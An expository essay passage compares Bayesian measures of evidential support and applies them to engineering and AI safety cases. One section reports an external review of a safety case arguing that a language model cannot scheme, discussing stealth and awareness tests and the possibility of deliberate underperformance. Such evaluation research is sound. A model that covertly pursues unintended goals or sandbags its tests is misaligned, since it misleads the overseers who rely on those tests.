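A plant owner who reads that the shutdown monitor's pass provides 6.9 decibans of evidence still needs a prior to work out how much more confident to be that the monitor works. The main rivals to Good's measure and KO include the prior in the score, and their defenders give different reasons for this.

### Milne's proof for the log ratio

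The case for the log ratio includes a proof. Milne (1996), in *log[P(h/eb)/P(h/b)] Is the One True Measure of Confirmation*, lists five conditions that any measure of confirmation should plausibly meet:

1. The measure satisfies the sign condition.
2. It depends only on the probabilities of the claim, the evidence and their combinations.
3. Of two results that are equally probable overall, the one that the claim makes more probable gives at least as much support. Of two results that the claim makes equally probable, the one that is less probable overall gives at least as much support.
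4. Successive results combine in a regular way. In particular, if two results together give no support, the support from the first and the further support from the second add up to zero.
5. If two claims make a result equally probable, the result supports both equally.

Only the log ratio meets all five, apart from the choice of base for the logarithm.

Huber (2008), in *Milne’s Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, shows that a small change to Milne's conditions leads to a different measure. Milne compares P(E|C) with P(E), the overall probability of the evidence. Huber compares P(E|C) with P(E|¬C), rewrites the conditions to match, and uses the same proof to derive Good's measure.

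Both measures meet Milne's first four conditions, so the fifth decides between them. Milne's version requires a pass to support soundness and a hidden fault equally, because a pass is equally probable under both hypotheses. Huber's version requires this only if a pass is also as probable when the first hypothesis is false as when the second is false, and it isn't. Glass and McCartney's condition raises the same disagreement, and neither proof gives much help to someone who is undecided about it. Huber concludes that such proofs show what a measure is sensitive to but can't settle what we should attend to.

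Fitelson objected that Milne's proof needs strong assumptions about continuity, and the objection also applies to Huber's version of the proof. Huber answers that a measure has to work for every way of assigning probabilities, and there are infinitely many of those even for a handful of statements. He leaves open whether the measure's values must also form a continuous interval, as Milne assumes.

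The fifth condition rests on the idea that a claim deserves credit only for how well it predicts the evidence. *A Note on Confirmation and Matthew Properties* (Roche, 2014) follows the philosopher Roberto Festa in calling P(E|C) / P(E) the claim's predictive success. For the undecided assessor, soundness has a predictive success of 0.98 / 0.59, or 1.66. The log ratio depends only on predictive success. When two claims have the same predictive success on favourable evidence, the difference, Good's measure, Z and Shogenji's measure all assign more support to the claim that was already more probable. Festa calls this a Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving to those who already have. Anyone who thinks that evidence should not favour claims that were already more probable has a reason to prefer the log ratio.

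### The difference as the change in belief

The difference between posterior and prior is the change in belief itself, without rescaling, and it is the figure needed for budgeting. Suppose running the plant with a defective monitor would cost £10 million on average. The pass then lowers the sceptic's expected loss by 0.25 × £10 million, or £2.5 million, and the optimist's by about £0.8 million. Calculating either figure from the 6.9 decibans would also require the prior.

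Some intuitions favour the difference measure as well. In *Measuring confirmation*, Christensen compares evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 with evidence that raises one from 0.1 to 0.9. The second seems much more powerful, and its difference is far larger. The log ratio ranks the first slightly higher, because it multiplies the probability by 10 rather than 9. Good's measure also ranks the second higher, since the likelihood ratios are about 10 and 81, so the example doesn't favour the difference over Good's measure.

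Christensen objects that the difference measure allows only a little support for claims that are already probable. Once an assessor is 99.9% sure that the monitor works, even the evidence that made the assessor so sure scores at most 0.001, so a confident assessor oddly seems to have no significant grounds for confidence.

Using the probabilities the assessor held before each item arrived would restore some of this support, but how much support an item gives would then depend on when it was found. In Christensen's example, someone finds deer droppings in a wood, becomes nearly certain that deer live there, and then finds a shed antler. The antler is as good a sign of deer as the droppings, but it raises the probability much less because it was found second.

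### Christensen and Joyce on evidence already known

The Christensen-Joyce measure, P(C|E) − P(C|¬E), is meant to handle evidence that an assessor already believes. Suppose a colleague tells the undecided assessor by phone that the monitor passed, and the assessor becomes 99% sure of it. The probability that the monitor works rises from 0.50 to 0.822. Becoming certain of the pass would add only another 0.008, so the pass now gives almost no support on the difference measure. Good's measure also drops, from 6.9 decibans to 0.2, because the assessor now expects a pass whether or not the monitor works. The Christensen-Joyce measure stays at 0.81 because the call changed neither of the probabilities it compares.

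Christensen explains this by splitting the measure into two parts. P(C) − P(C|¬E) is the support the claim already gets from the assessor's belief in the evidence, and P(C|E) − P(C) is the further support certainty in the evidence would add. As the assessor becomes more certain of the pass, the first part grows by as much as the second shrinks.

Christensen admits that this stability has limits. If the person in the wood becomes almost certain of both the droppings and the antler, neither gives much support on this measure, because either would be enough on its own.

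Climenhaga's murder weapon example is a more serious problem, because naming the sector of the forest where the weapon lies lowers the score. One defence is that evidence supports a hypothesis by removing the doubts that would arise if the evidence were false. Climenhaga replies that learning that the weapon is in sector 12 removes both the doubt about whether it is in the forest and the doubt about which sector it is in, so counting only the second is arbitrary.

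Restricting the measure to reports that do not entail each other would not help. "It is in one of sectors 1 to 10" scores higher than "it is in sector 12", although the two reports exclude each other.

An assessor can still use the measure to see how much their confidence depends on one statement being true, which helps when deciding which records to double-check.

### Z as an extension of logic

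Crupi and colleagues defend Z with their own version of the condition on entailment. Their version requires proof to score higher than any evidence short of proof, and refutation to score lower than any evidence short of refutation, whatever the priors. The difference measure violates this condition, since it can give proof a lower score for the optimist than it gives an ordinary pass for the undecided assessor.

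Of the eight earlier measures Crupi and colleagues list, only KO meets the condition, along with its ordinal equivalent, Good's measure. Fitelson had argued for these measures partly on the ground that, historically, only they gave proof the highest score and refutation the lowest while also rising with the posterior. Z does all of this too, so Crupi and colleagues conclude that the uniqueness was merely historical.

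Z is also symmetric in a way that Good's measure is not. If one statement rules out another, the second rules out the first, and Z is likewise the same in both directions whenever the evidence is unfavourable. With a failed campaign as the evidence and the monitor's being sound as the hypothesis, Z is −0.951, and it is the same with the two reversed. Good's measure gives −16.0 decibans in one direction and −15.3 in the other.

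Fitelson's condition on independent evidence counts against Z, which gives the sceptic's two passes different scores, 0.28 and 0.58. The scores still combine consistently if each is read as the share of remaining doubt that a pass removes. The first pass leaves 72% of the sceptic's doubt and the second leaves 42% of that, so together they leave about 30%. But nobody can calculate the scores without knowing the sceptic's prior.

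### Shogenji's rule for combined claims

Shogenji (2009), in *The degree of epistemic justification and the conjunction fallacy*, starts from the aim of gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones. He argues that how far evidence justifies a belief depends on the prior as well as the posterior. He also adds a condition for two claims that are independent and remain independent given the evidence. If both reach the threshold for acceptance, the claim that both are true must reach it too, and if both fall short, the combined claim must also fall short.

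A threshold on the posterior breaks this rule, as the seven-component safety case showed. Shogenji's measure obeys the rule because the probabilities of independent claims multiply, so their logarithms add. For two claims together it is

1 − [log P(C₁|E) + log P(C₂|E)] / [log P(C₁) + log P(C₂)]

The fraction for the combined claim always lies between the fractions for the two separate claims, so its score lies between their scores. *Confirmation and justification. A commentary on Shogenji's measure* shows that the most general measure meeting the requirement ranks evidence in the same order as Shogenji's.

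An assessor who relies on Shogenji's measure may have to accept claims that are probably false. Suppose a safety case rests on 50 independent claims, and the evidence raises the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.98. Shogenji's measure is 0.97 for each claim and 0.97 for all 50 together, but the probability that all 50 are true is only 0.36. A single claim can also score well without being probable. One that rises from one in a million to 0.5 scores 0.95. A regulator could reasonably want the combined score to fall as the list of claims grows, because each new claim is another way for the safety case to be wrong.

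Shogenji also uses the measure to explain the conjunction fallacy. *Shogenji's measure of justification and the inverse conjunction fallacy* (2013) objects that the explanation does not extend naturally to a closely related error, which people make without any explicit evidence. This objection counts against the measure as a psychological explanation but does not affect the argument about thresholds.

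### Evidence for the monitor, offered for the monitor and its backup

Suppose the plant also has a backup shutdown system. The undecided assessor gives it a 0.8 chance of working, whether or not the monitor is sound. The campaign tests only the monitor, but a pass raises the probability that the monitor and the backup both work from 0.40 to 0.66. The pass therefore confirms the combined claim, although the probability that the backup works stays at 0.8. A safety case could then cite the pass as evidence for the whole shutdown system.

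Like the coin toss added to the monitor claim earlier, this is a case of what philosophers call the problem of irrelevant conjunction. The table shows how much a pass or a failure supports each claim:

| Measure | Pass: monitor | Pass: monitor and backup | Failure: monitor | Failure: monitor and backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's measure (decibans) | 6.9 | 4.7 | −16.0 | −15.3 |
| KO | 0.66 | 0.50 | −0.95 | −0.94 |
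| Difference | 0.33 | 0.26 | −0.48 | −0.38 |
| Log ratio | 0.22 | 0.22 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Christensen-Joyce | 0.81 | 0.64 | −0.81 | −0.64 |
| Z | 0.66 | 0.44 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| Shogenji's measure | 0.73 | 0.55 | −4.36 | −3.30 |

Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, prove the result Earman's reply needs, that a pass confirms the combined claim less than the original one on both the difference and the likelihood ratio. The difference is multiplied by the probability of the addition, 0.8, and so falls from 0.33 to about 0.26. The likelihood ratio shrinks because the combined claim can also be false when the monitor is sound and only the backup is broken. Such plants pass the campaign 98% of the time, which raises the probability of a pass under the counterclaim from 0.20 to 0.33.

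They also loosen the definition of an irrelevant addition. Fitelson had earlier required the addition to be independent of the claim, the evidence and the two together. Hawthorne and Fitelson require only that, if the monitor is sound, the state of the backup makes no difference to the chance of a pass. So their result still holds even if the same company made both systems. Suppose the backup has a 0.8 chance of working if the monitor is sound but only 0.6 if it is not. A pass then raises the probability that the backup works from 0.70 to 0.77, but every figure in the table stays the same.

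As in the coin example, the log ratio does not fall. A defender of the measure can accept this as the right result for predictive success, but it is a poor result for a safety case, because someone could keep adding untested components without lowering the score.

Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, point out that the solution looks much worse when the evidence is unfavourable. They imagine a researcher who learns that evidence counts against his hypothesis and responds by adding an unrelated hypothesis to it. On most measures, the evidence counts less heavily against the combination than against the original alone. In the plant, a manufacturer whose monitor failed could make the failure count less heavily by claiming that the monitor and the backup both work.

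Crupi and Tentori want an irrelevant addition to reduce favourable support without reducing unfavourable support. They prove that none of the eight measures in their list does both, but that Z does, because its formula differs for the two kinds of evidence. For unfavourable evidence, Z equals predictive success minus one, which an irrelevant addition leaves unchanged.

Fitelson suggested to Crupi and Tentori that adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis should weaken both the support and the counterevidence it receives. They answer that this conflicts with giving refutation the lowest possible score. If engineers find a hazardous state that the monitor misses, the finding refutes the original safety claim both alone and combined with an irrelevant one, so both versions must get the same lowest score. But this only shows that the rule needs an exception for refutation. Brössel discusses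 a version with that exception, which Good's measure and KO both satisfy.

The researcher in their story also hopes to make the unfavourable evidence negligible, and whether he can depends on the measure. If the manufacturer adds ten unrelated claims, each with a probability of one half, the difference measure for the failed campaign goes from −0.48 to −0.0005. However many such claims it adds, Good's measure never rises above −13.1 decibans. The paradox is therefore serious for the difference measure but fairly mild for Good's.

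Adding the backup to the claim doesn't make it more probable, either. After the failure, the chance that the monitor works is 0.024, and the chance that both the monitor and the backup work is 0.020. A reviewer who also looks at these posteriors won't mistake the combined claim for the safer one.

### Joyce's pluralism and Brössel's proof

Joyce thinks there is no single right measure. In a passage that Brössel quotes, he writes that the measures "capture different, but entirely legitimate, concepts of evidence". For example, he takes the log ratio to reflect a change in total evidence, which he measures by probabilities, and Good's measure to reflect a change in net evidence, which he measures by odds.

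Christensen compares the question to asking how much financial support a politician gets from an interest group. One could count the dollars, calculate the group's share of the politician's funds, or ask whether the politician could manage without the group. Nobody expects these measures to give the same ranking or thinks that only one of them measures real support.

Pluralism is more attractive because Brössel proved that no measure, existing or future, can make all four of his chosen arguments valid. One argument treats confirmation as an extension of logic, so every proven claim must get the highest score. In another, Huber argues that confirmation should lead us to the most informative true theories, so the more informative of two claims, meaning the one with the lower prior, must get more support whenever their posteriors are close enough.

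Suppose engineers prove that the monitor detects every hazardous state. This also proves the weaker claim that it detects every state of overheating. The logical argument requires equal scores for the two claims, while Huber's requires a higher score for the stronger one, so no measure can satisfy both. The difference measure makes Huber's argument valid but not the logical one, while Good's measure and KO do the reverse. Each of these measures makes three of the four arguments valid, so counting arguments does not favor any of them.

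Brössel finds pluralism very attractive but thinks its supporters still need to show that a theory of confirmation requires at least two measures, and to find criteria for rejecting measures that capture nothing important. Without such criteria, someone could defend any formula with the right sign as measuring its own sense of "support".

Such criteria are hard to agree on. Festa and Cevolani (2017), in *Unfolding the Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*, look for principles that all measures of increase in probability satisfy, and find fewer than expected. For example, the measure P(C) × [P(C|E) − P(C)] meets their basic conditions but violates the intuitive principle that, of two claims that reach the same posterior, the one that started lower received more support. If a claim reaches 0.99, this measure gives a score of 0.245 if the claim started at 0.5 and only 0.089 if it started at 0.1.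 They also show that some measures violate even Joyce's weak likelihood principle.

Pluralism resolves some of the dispute. Someone who says that the pass raised their confidence by 33 percentage points does not disagree with someone who says that it multiplied the odds by 4.9. But a regulator who sets a threshold for evidence has to choose a measure, and most of the old arguments still apply to that choice. If the regulator wants one figure for people with different priors, for example, the case for Good's measure and KO still holds, even if every rival describes something real.

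A developer who picked the measure after seeing the result could also make the same evidence look strong or weak. For a claim with a prior of 0.9, the monitor's pass scores 0.78 on Z, where the maximum is 1, but only 0.08 on the difference measure. The regulator can prevent this by fixing the question and the measure before the tests begin.

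## What happened when the measures were applied to safety cases?

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying several measures, without asking anyone to settle on one. They specify where in a safety case assessors should use them.

### Weighing evidence at the ends of the branches

An Assurance 2.0 case works like an informal proof whose inner steps should be deductive. The claims at the ends of its branches rest on evidence, so Bloomfield and Rushby treat them as premises. An assessor accepts each premise once the weight of evidence crosses the threshold. Clarissa, a prototype software tool from a project led by Honeywell, lets users attach a confirmation measure to a piece of evidence and mark the step as "accepted".

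Suppose the threshold for the shutdown monitor is 10 decibans. One passed campaign, worth 6.9 decibans, would not be enough, but two independent passes, worth 13.8, would. The claim then counts as true in the rest of the argument, and the proof is the same whether the evidence exceeded the threshold by 4 decibans or by 40.

An argument is either sound or unsound, and it is sound if every step holds, every premise has enough evidence and any remaining doubts are negligible. Soundness doesn't show how confident to be in the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if engineers lowered the threshold for evidence and tested less thoroughly, the argument would stay sound, but people should trust it less. After judging an argument sound, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore switch to the posterior probability of each claim and combine these probabilities up the argument tree.

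Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases. Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from all 12 by altering the inventors' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods failed because they used probability to judge both whether the argument is coherent and how much confidence it deserves.

### Low, medium and high

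Bloomfield and Rushby advise against putting numbers on the weight of evidence, or on the probabilities behind it, in most cases. They think assessors can get most of the benefit from ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high". They also warn against using one measure's numerical value as a rigid test. They see numerical experiments mainly as a way to improve qualitative judgement. In everyday use, then, the threshold is a judgement that the evidence is strong enough, rather than a figure such as 10 decibans.

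Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a method in between, where experts choose words and software replaces them with stand-in numbers:

| Expert's description | Stand-in probability |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1.0 |
| Very confident | 0.99 |
| Confident | 0.9 |
| Neutral | 0.5 |
| Surprised if true | 0.1 |
| Very surprised if true | 0.01 |

In their example, an expert who is neutral about a claim becomes confident after seeing the evidence. The log ratio is log (0.9 / 0.5), or 0.26. They call this "rather lukewarm" and suggest checking another measure, such as Good's. But 0.26 is close to the maximum for someone who starts out neutral, since even certainty would give only 0.30. Good's measure is more informative here, giving 9.5 decibans if the expert becomes confident and 20.0 if very confident. An assessor who relied on the log ratio alone might reject good evidence, which supports the advice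 to use more than one measure.

The words are also coarse. An assessor would be very confident that a sound monitor will pass its campaign, but the 0.20 chance that a defective one will pass falls between "surprised" and "neutral". The pass is worth 10.0 decibans if the assessor chooses "surprised" and 3.0 if they choose "neutral", while the original likelihoods give 6.9.

### Something measured and something useful

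Bloomfield and Rushby divide the use of evidence into two steps. The first goes from the evidence to a claim about "something measured", for example that the monitor passed every test in the agreed campaign. The second goes from that claim to one about "something useful", for example that the monitor detects every hazardous state. This step needs a theory of why the tests would reveal detection faults. They recommend weighing the evidence in relation to the useful claim.

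Weighing evidence against the measured claim can greatly overstate its value. Suppose the evidence is a signed test report, which would record a pass with probability 0.99 if the monitor passed and 0.001 if it did not. A recorded pass then provides 30 decibans of evidence that the monitor passed, but only 6.9 decibans that the monitor detects every hazardous state, because one defective monitor in five also passes.

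Comparing the measured claim with the useful claim can also show that one of them is misstated. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked its statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no bullet holes, because the sample contained only planes that had survived. If hits to the engines usually brought a plane down, few planes would return with holes there, so the low count for the engines was a reason to protect them. The measured claim was about damage, which made the fuselage seem most in need of armour, while the useful claim was about survival.

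### Looking for defeaters

An assessor who estimates P(E|¬C) has to imagine that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby value this because it helps the assessor find two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence does not adequately support the claim, and a rebutting defeater is evidence that contradicts the claim.

An assessor could look for undercutting defeaters by asking how a defective monitor might have passed. Perhaps the campaign never included a state in which two sensors fail at once. To look for rebutting defeaters, the assessor could ask what else would probably have happened if the monitor had a blind spot. There might be near misses in the logs of other plants with the same model, which the assessor could check. Engineers must then refute each defeater they find, change the system or the safety case to remove it, or record it as a remaining doubt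 and judge whether the risk is acceptable.

The measures also help in choosing what evidence to collect next. Bloomfield and Rushby advise looking for results that would be surprising, given the evidence so far, unless the claim were true. They derive this from the rule

P(C|E₁, E₂) / P(C|E₁) = P(E₂|C, E₁) / P(E₂|E₁)

A second result raises the probability of the claim most when that result is likely if the claim is true but unlikely given only the first result. After one pass, the sceptic gives a near-repeat of the campaign a 93% chance of passing, so a second pass multiplies the probability that the monitor is sound by only 1.06. The sceptic gives an independent campaign a 47% chance of passing, so a pass there doubles the probability. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest following successful tests with a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, which examines a program's code without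 running it.

### The test oracle in numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle that engineers had checked only before the requirements changed. KO was zero because an unsound oracle was as likely as a sound one to earn the same good record. A value of exactly zero depends on the assumption that any flaw in the oracle affects only the changed requirements. If the oracle could also mishandle the old ones, the earlier check would probably have revealed that flaw. The table uses a 95% chance of a good record for a sound oracle and for one that mishandles only the changed requirements, and a 10% chance for one that mishandles the old ones.

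| Share of unsound oracles that mishandle only the changed requirements | P(E\|¬C) | KO | Good's measure (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 5.5 |

Splitting the claim in two may be more helpful. For the claim that the oracle handles the unchanged requirements correctly, the likelihoods are 0.95 and 0.10, and KO is 0.81. For the claim that it handles the changed requirements correctly, KO is zero if flaws of the two kinds are unrelated. The engineers can then keep the old record as evidence for the first claim and recheck the oracle only on the changed requirements.

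### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) used Assurance 2.0 to assess an AI safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. The case concerned whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, could scheme, which means covertly pursue goals that its developer did not intend.

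The company argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them. The company then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified the meaning of the top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft, but had little other contact with the reviewers. Two of the six weighed the evidence. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, and answered with one of five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

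| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

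The reviewers concluded that the evidence moderately confirmed narrow claims about how the model behaved on these tests, but only weakly confirmed the more useful claim that the model lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

The test results gave only moderate confirmation even to the claim that the model does worse than humans on the tests. One reason for caution is that there were few human results to compare with, and they varied a lot. Google DeepMind had acknowledged this, and also that a model might do better with improved supporting software or might deliberately underperform.

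Of the five stealth tests, the two that most directly involved concealment provided most of the support for Google DeepMind's claim. A third tested long-term strategy, and the reviewers gave it less weight because a model could fail it through poor planning rather than a lack of stealth. They thought the other two revealed little about stealth specifically, and that their results counted slightly against the claim.

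### Eleven tests that counted as about three

In nine of Google DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it could not complete its task without changing a setting. The other two each tested a different ability, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests.

A model might fail all nine tests for a single reason unrelated to awareness, such as giving up easily or being bad at using software tools. Once such a model has failed one test, it is likely to fail the other eight, so those failures add little evidence that it lacks awareness.

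Suppose, as an invented example, that a model without situational awareness always fails a test, while a model with it fails half the time. Each independent failure then doubles the odds that the model lacks awareness, adding 3.0 decibans. Eleven independent failures would add 33.1 decibans, and three would add 9.0. If eleven failures provided only as much evidence as three independent ones, counting all eleven as independent would overstate the odds by a factor of 256.

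The nine similar tests still made it less likely that the model had failed by chance, which supports the narrow claim that it does not reliably show this behaviour. They could not show whether it would behave differently elsewhere.

Some kinds of awareness could escape all eleven tests. Most of the tests ran in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over many sessions or comes from stored information. The reviewers also noted that the tests covered only the language model, which is one of eleven components in their own description of a deployed system. The others include memory, access to tools and safety monitors.

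Suppose, to continue the calculation, that half of all models with dangerous awareness have a kind that the tests cannot reveal. These models fail every test. The chance that a model with dangerous awareness fails three independent tests is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.125 ≈ 0.56

The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, so the three failures provide only 2.5 decibans of evidence about deployment. They provide 9.0 decibans for the narrower claim that the model lacks the kind of awareness the tests can reveal. Making all eleven tests independent would raise the deployment figure only to 3.0 decibans. Google DeepMind would gain far more from tests that could reveal the other kinds of awareness.

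The reviewers also pointed out that the safety case never defined "basic" situational awareness. Without a definition, it is unclear which models the counterclaim covers, so P(E|¬C) has no definite value.

The six grades may make the evidence look weaker than it would to someone who accepts the rest of Google DeepMind's argument. If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. If an assessor gives each inability a probability of 0.7 and treats them as independent, the probability that the model lacks at least one ability is 0.91. But one problem could undermine both sets of tests, such as deliberate underperformance by the model on all of them. The reviewers also rejected the premise that harm requires both abilities.

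### Why the reviewers gave no numbers

The reviewers knew that they could express their comparisons as likelihood ratios, but gave three reasons for not reporting figures:

- The likelihoods would be highly subjective.
- The pieces of evidence overlapped and were not independent.
- The main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results carried over to deployment, rather than about how to add up the evidence precisely.

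The third reason overlaps with the first. Doubt about whether results carry over to deployment is doubt about P(E|¬C), and a measure can include it, as the calculation with undetectable awareness does. But as with the monitor's hidden faults, nobody has good grounds for choosing a value, in this case the share of dangerous models that the tests would miss.

Grades avoid false precision, but they make disagreements harder to trace to their source. Someone who thinks the evidence about stealth deserves "moderate" instead of "weak" cannot tell from the grade which likelihood they dispute. The reviewers' written reasons help, especially for the weak grades, where the reviewers give other explanations for the same failures. A range of likelihoods for each claim could have made the disagreement clearer without suggesting that anyone knew the exact values.

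### A useful process with less useful results

The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued the process because it made them examine the evidence systematically from different angles. But they found its outputs "not directly useful" and recommended the exercise only if time permits.

Applying the measures can reveal overlap between tests. Most of the eleven awareness tests tested the same thing, though someone who only counted them could have taken them for eleven pieces of evidence. The overlap becomes clear when assessors ask what would make a model fail all of them. Knowing which abilities the tests left out is more helpful to a developer than the resulting grade of "weak".

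Several of the review's other major criticisms did not depend on confirmation measures. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They also looked for examples of severe harm that had not required exceptional stealth, and found the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers. Many of the reviewers' later criticisms were already among the doubts they had written down after first reading the case.

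The verdict on the measures is useful feedback, but it comes from two people working on one case. Nobody compared their work with a similar team's examination of the evidence without the idea of confirmation. The verdict also provides little evidence about numerical scores, since the reviewers did not publish any. Bloomfield helped to invent Assurance 2.0 and co-wrote the review, so the review is not an independent test of the method, but his involvement makes its unflattering verdict on the outputs more believable.

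The grades also had little chance to be useful because the reviewers had already found unresolved defeaters and gaps in the argument. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers use the weight of evidence to help decide whether to accept a premise in an otherwise sound argument. Even strong evidence at the ends of the branches would not have made this argument sound. For the same reason, the reviewers did not assess overall confidence. The grades might matter more in a case that had passed those earlier checks and whose acceptance depended on one or two pieces of evidence.

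A better trial would have several assessors weigh the same evidence separately before discussing it. A regulator would have more reason to rely on grades that agreed, and assessors whose grades differed could compare their likelihoods to find out why. The reviewers recommend making individual assessments before group discussion, to avoid groupthink.

### Responses and wider use

Google DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly. It could reasonably object that the reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision to what may have been exploratory research. The reviewers acknowledged this uncertainty, praised the company for publishing its argument and tests, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to a failing specific to Google DeepMind.

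It is unclear whether anyone has used confirmation measures in another AI safety case since April 2026. Earlier work was mostly tentative. In 2020, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* proposed only "experimental use" of KO. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a hypothetical case about cyberattacks.

Other numerical methods for judging confidence have also seen limited adoption, which Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, attribute to problems including subjectivity, results that are hard to interpret and doubts about whether the methods are trustworthy. Their own method lets assessors describe confidence in ordinary words, which it represents as fuzzy sets. A value can belong partly to a fuzzy set, so a confidence of 0.8 might count as partly "high" and partly "very high". Assessors also write explicit rules, which others can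 inspect, for combining their judgements. The fuzzy sets keep the vagueness of a word like "high" in the calculation, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby's stand-in numbers replace each word with a single value.

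## Can a safety decision be made without a posterior probability?

Suppose the plant's owner can fit either the new shutdown monitor or an older model that costs £10,000 more. For simplicity, assume that the older model always works, that the new one causes no loss if it is sound, and that running the plant with a defective one would cost £10 million on average. The expected loss from choosing the new monitor is then

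P(¬C|E) × £10 million

The new monitor is the better choice only if its expected harm is less than £10,000, which requires P(¬C|E) to be below 0.001. In general, the most doubt the owner can accept is the extra cost of the safe option divided by the harm a defective monitor would cause. If the older model cost £1 million more, the owner could accept a doubt of up to 0.1.

After one passed campaign, the doubt is 0.65 for the sceptic, 0.17 for the undecided assessor and 0.02 for the optimist. With a price difference of £1 million, the optimist should choose the new monitor and the other two should choose the older one. All three agree on the costs and that the pass is worth 6.9 decibans, so their decisions differ because they started with different priors.

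Bloomfield and Rushby give a more general formula in their 2025 method, which allows for some risk even when the safety case is right:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + [1 − P(ok)] × R(not ok)

Here P(ok) is the probability that the assurance argument is correct, R(ok) is the risk if the argument is correct, and R(not ok) is the risk if it is not. Suppose the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000 if the argument is correct and 1 in 100 otherwise. With 99% confidence in the argument, the overall chance is about 1 in 9,000, and the 1% doubt accounts for about nine tenths of that chance.

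Some decisions do not need a probability. If the older monitor cost no more than the new one, the owner could choose it without weighing any evidence. An owner who looked only at the worst outcome of each option would also choose the older monitor, because its worst outcome costs £10,000 and the new one's costs £10 million. But no ordinary test result could change that owner's mind, because a pass never completely rules out a blind spot.

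A rule based on error rates does use the evidence. The owner of many plants could fit every new monitor that passes a test, knowing that 2% of sound monitors will fail and 20% of defective ones will pass. These rates alone don't show how many of the fitted monitors will be defective. If 900 of 1,000 monitors are sound, 902 pass and 20 of those are defective. If only 100 are sound, 278 pass and 180 of those are defective.

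### Working back from an acceptable doubt

An owner who knows how much doubt is acceptable can calculate how strong the evidence must be. A doubt of at most 0.001 means posterior odds of at least 999, and dividing 999 by the prior odds gives the minimum required likelihood ratio. The last column of the table shows the doubt that would remain if the evidence had the same likelihood ratio of 100 (20 decibans) for every prior.

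| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed | Good's measure (decibans) | KO | Independent passes needed | Doubt left after 20 decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 0.820 | 2 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 111 | 20.5 | 0.982 | 3 | 0.0011 |
| 0.5 | 999 | 30.0 | 0.998 | 5 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 8,991 | 39.5 | 0.9998 | 6 | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 98,901 | 50.0 | 0.99998 | 8 | 0.50 |

The number of passes is correct only if every campaign could expose every blind spot. If 16% of defective monitors have a fault that no campaign can expose, the combined ratio cannot exceed 6.25, and repeated passes could satisfy only an owner who was already about 99.4% sure that the monitor was sound.

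### A fixed threshold on weight

If a regulator accepted every claim supported by 20 decibans of evidence, the remaining doubt would vary widely between claims. A claim with a prior probability of 0.9 would have about a 1 in 900 chance of being false, while one with a prior of 0.01 would have about a 1 in 2 chance. The threshold also doesn't depend on how much harm a failure would cause, so it would be the same for a monitor that protects a town as for one that protects a storeroom.

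Such a threshold can also be too strict. A claim with a prior of 0.9999 already meets the owner's requirement, but a new test worth only 10 decibans would not get it accepted. A defender of the threshold could reply that such a high prior must come from earlier evidence, which the assessor should also count. This works if everyone weighs all the evidence from the same starting point, but a threshold on total weight is then equivalent to a threshold on the posterior, with that starting point as the prior.

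The acceptance rule in Assurance 2.0 is less rigid than this, because Bloomfield and Rushby set no number and want assessors to consider their prior beliefs. Barrett and colleagues suggest that Bloomfield and Rushby set no number because the right threshold depends on the use, including how much harm the system could do. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby likewise said that engineers may lower thresholds for parts of a system that pose less risk. Harm can therefore affect the decision through the threshold, but the prior affects it only if the assessors remember to consider it. If they forget, a claim with a probability of 50% or less could become a premise of the safety argument.

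The later switch to posteriors in Assurance 2.0 could catch such a claim, but only if someone does the numerical assessment, which Bloomfield and Rushby treat as an additional tool.

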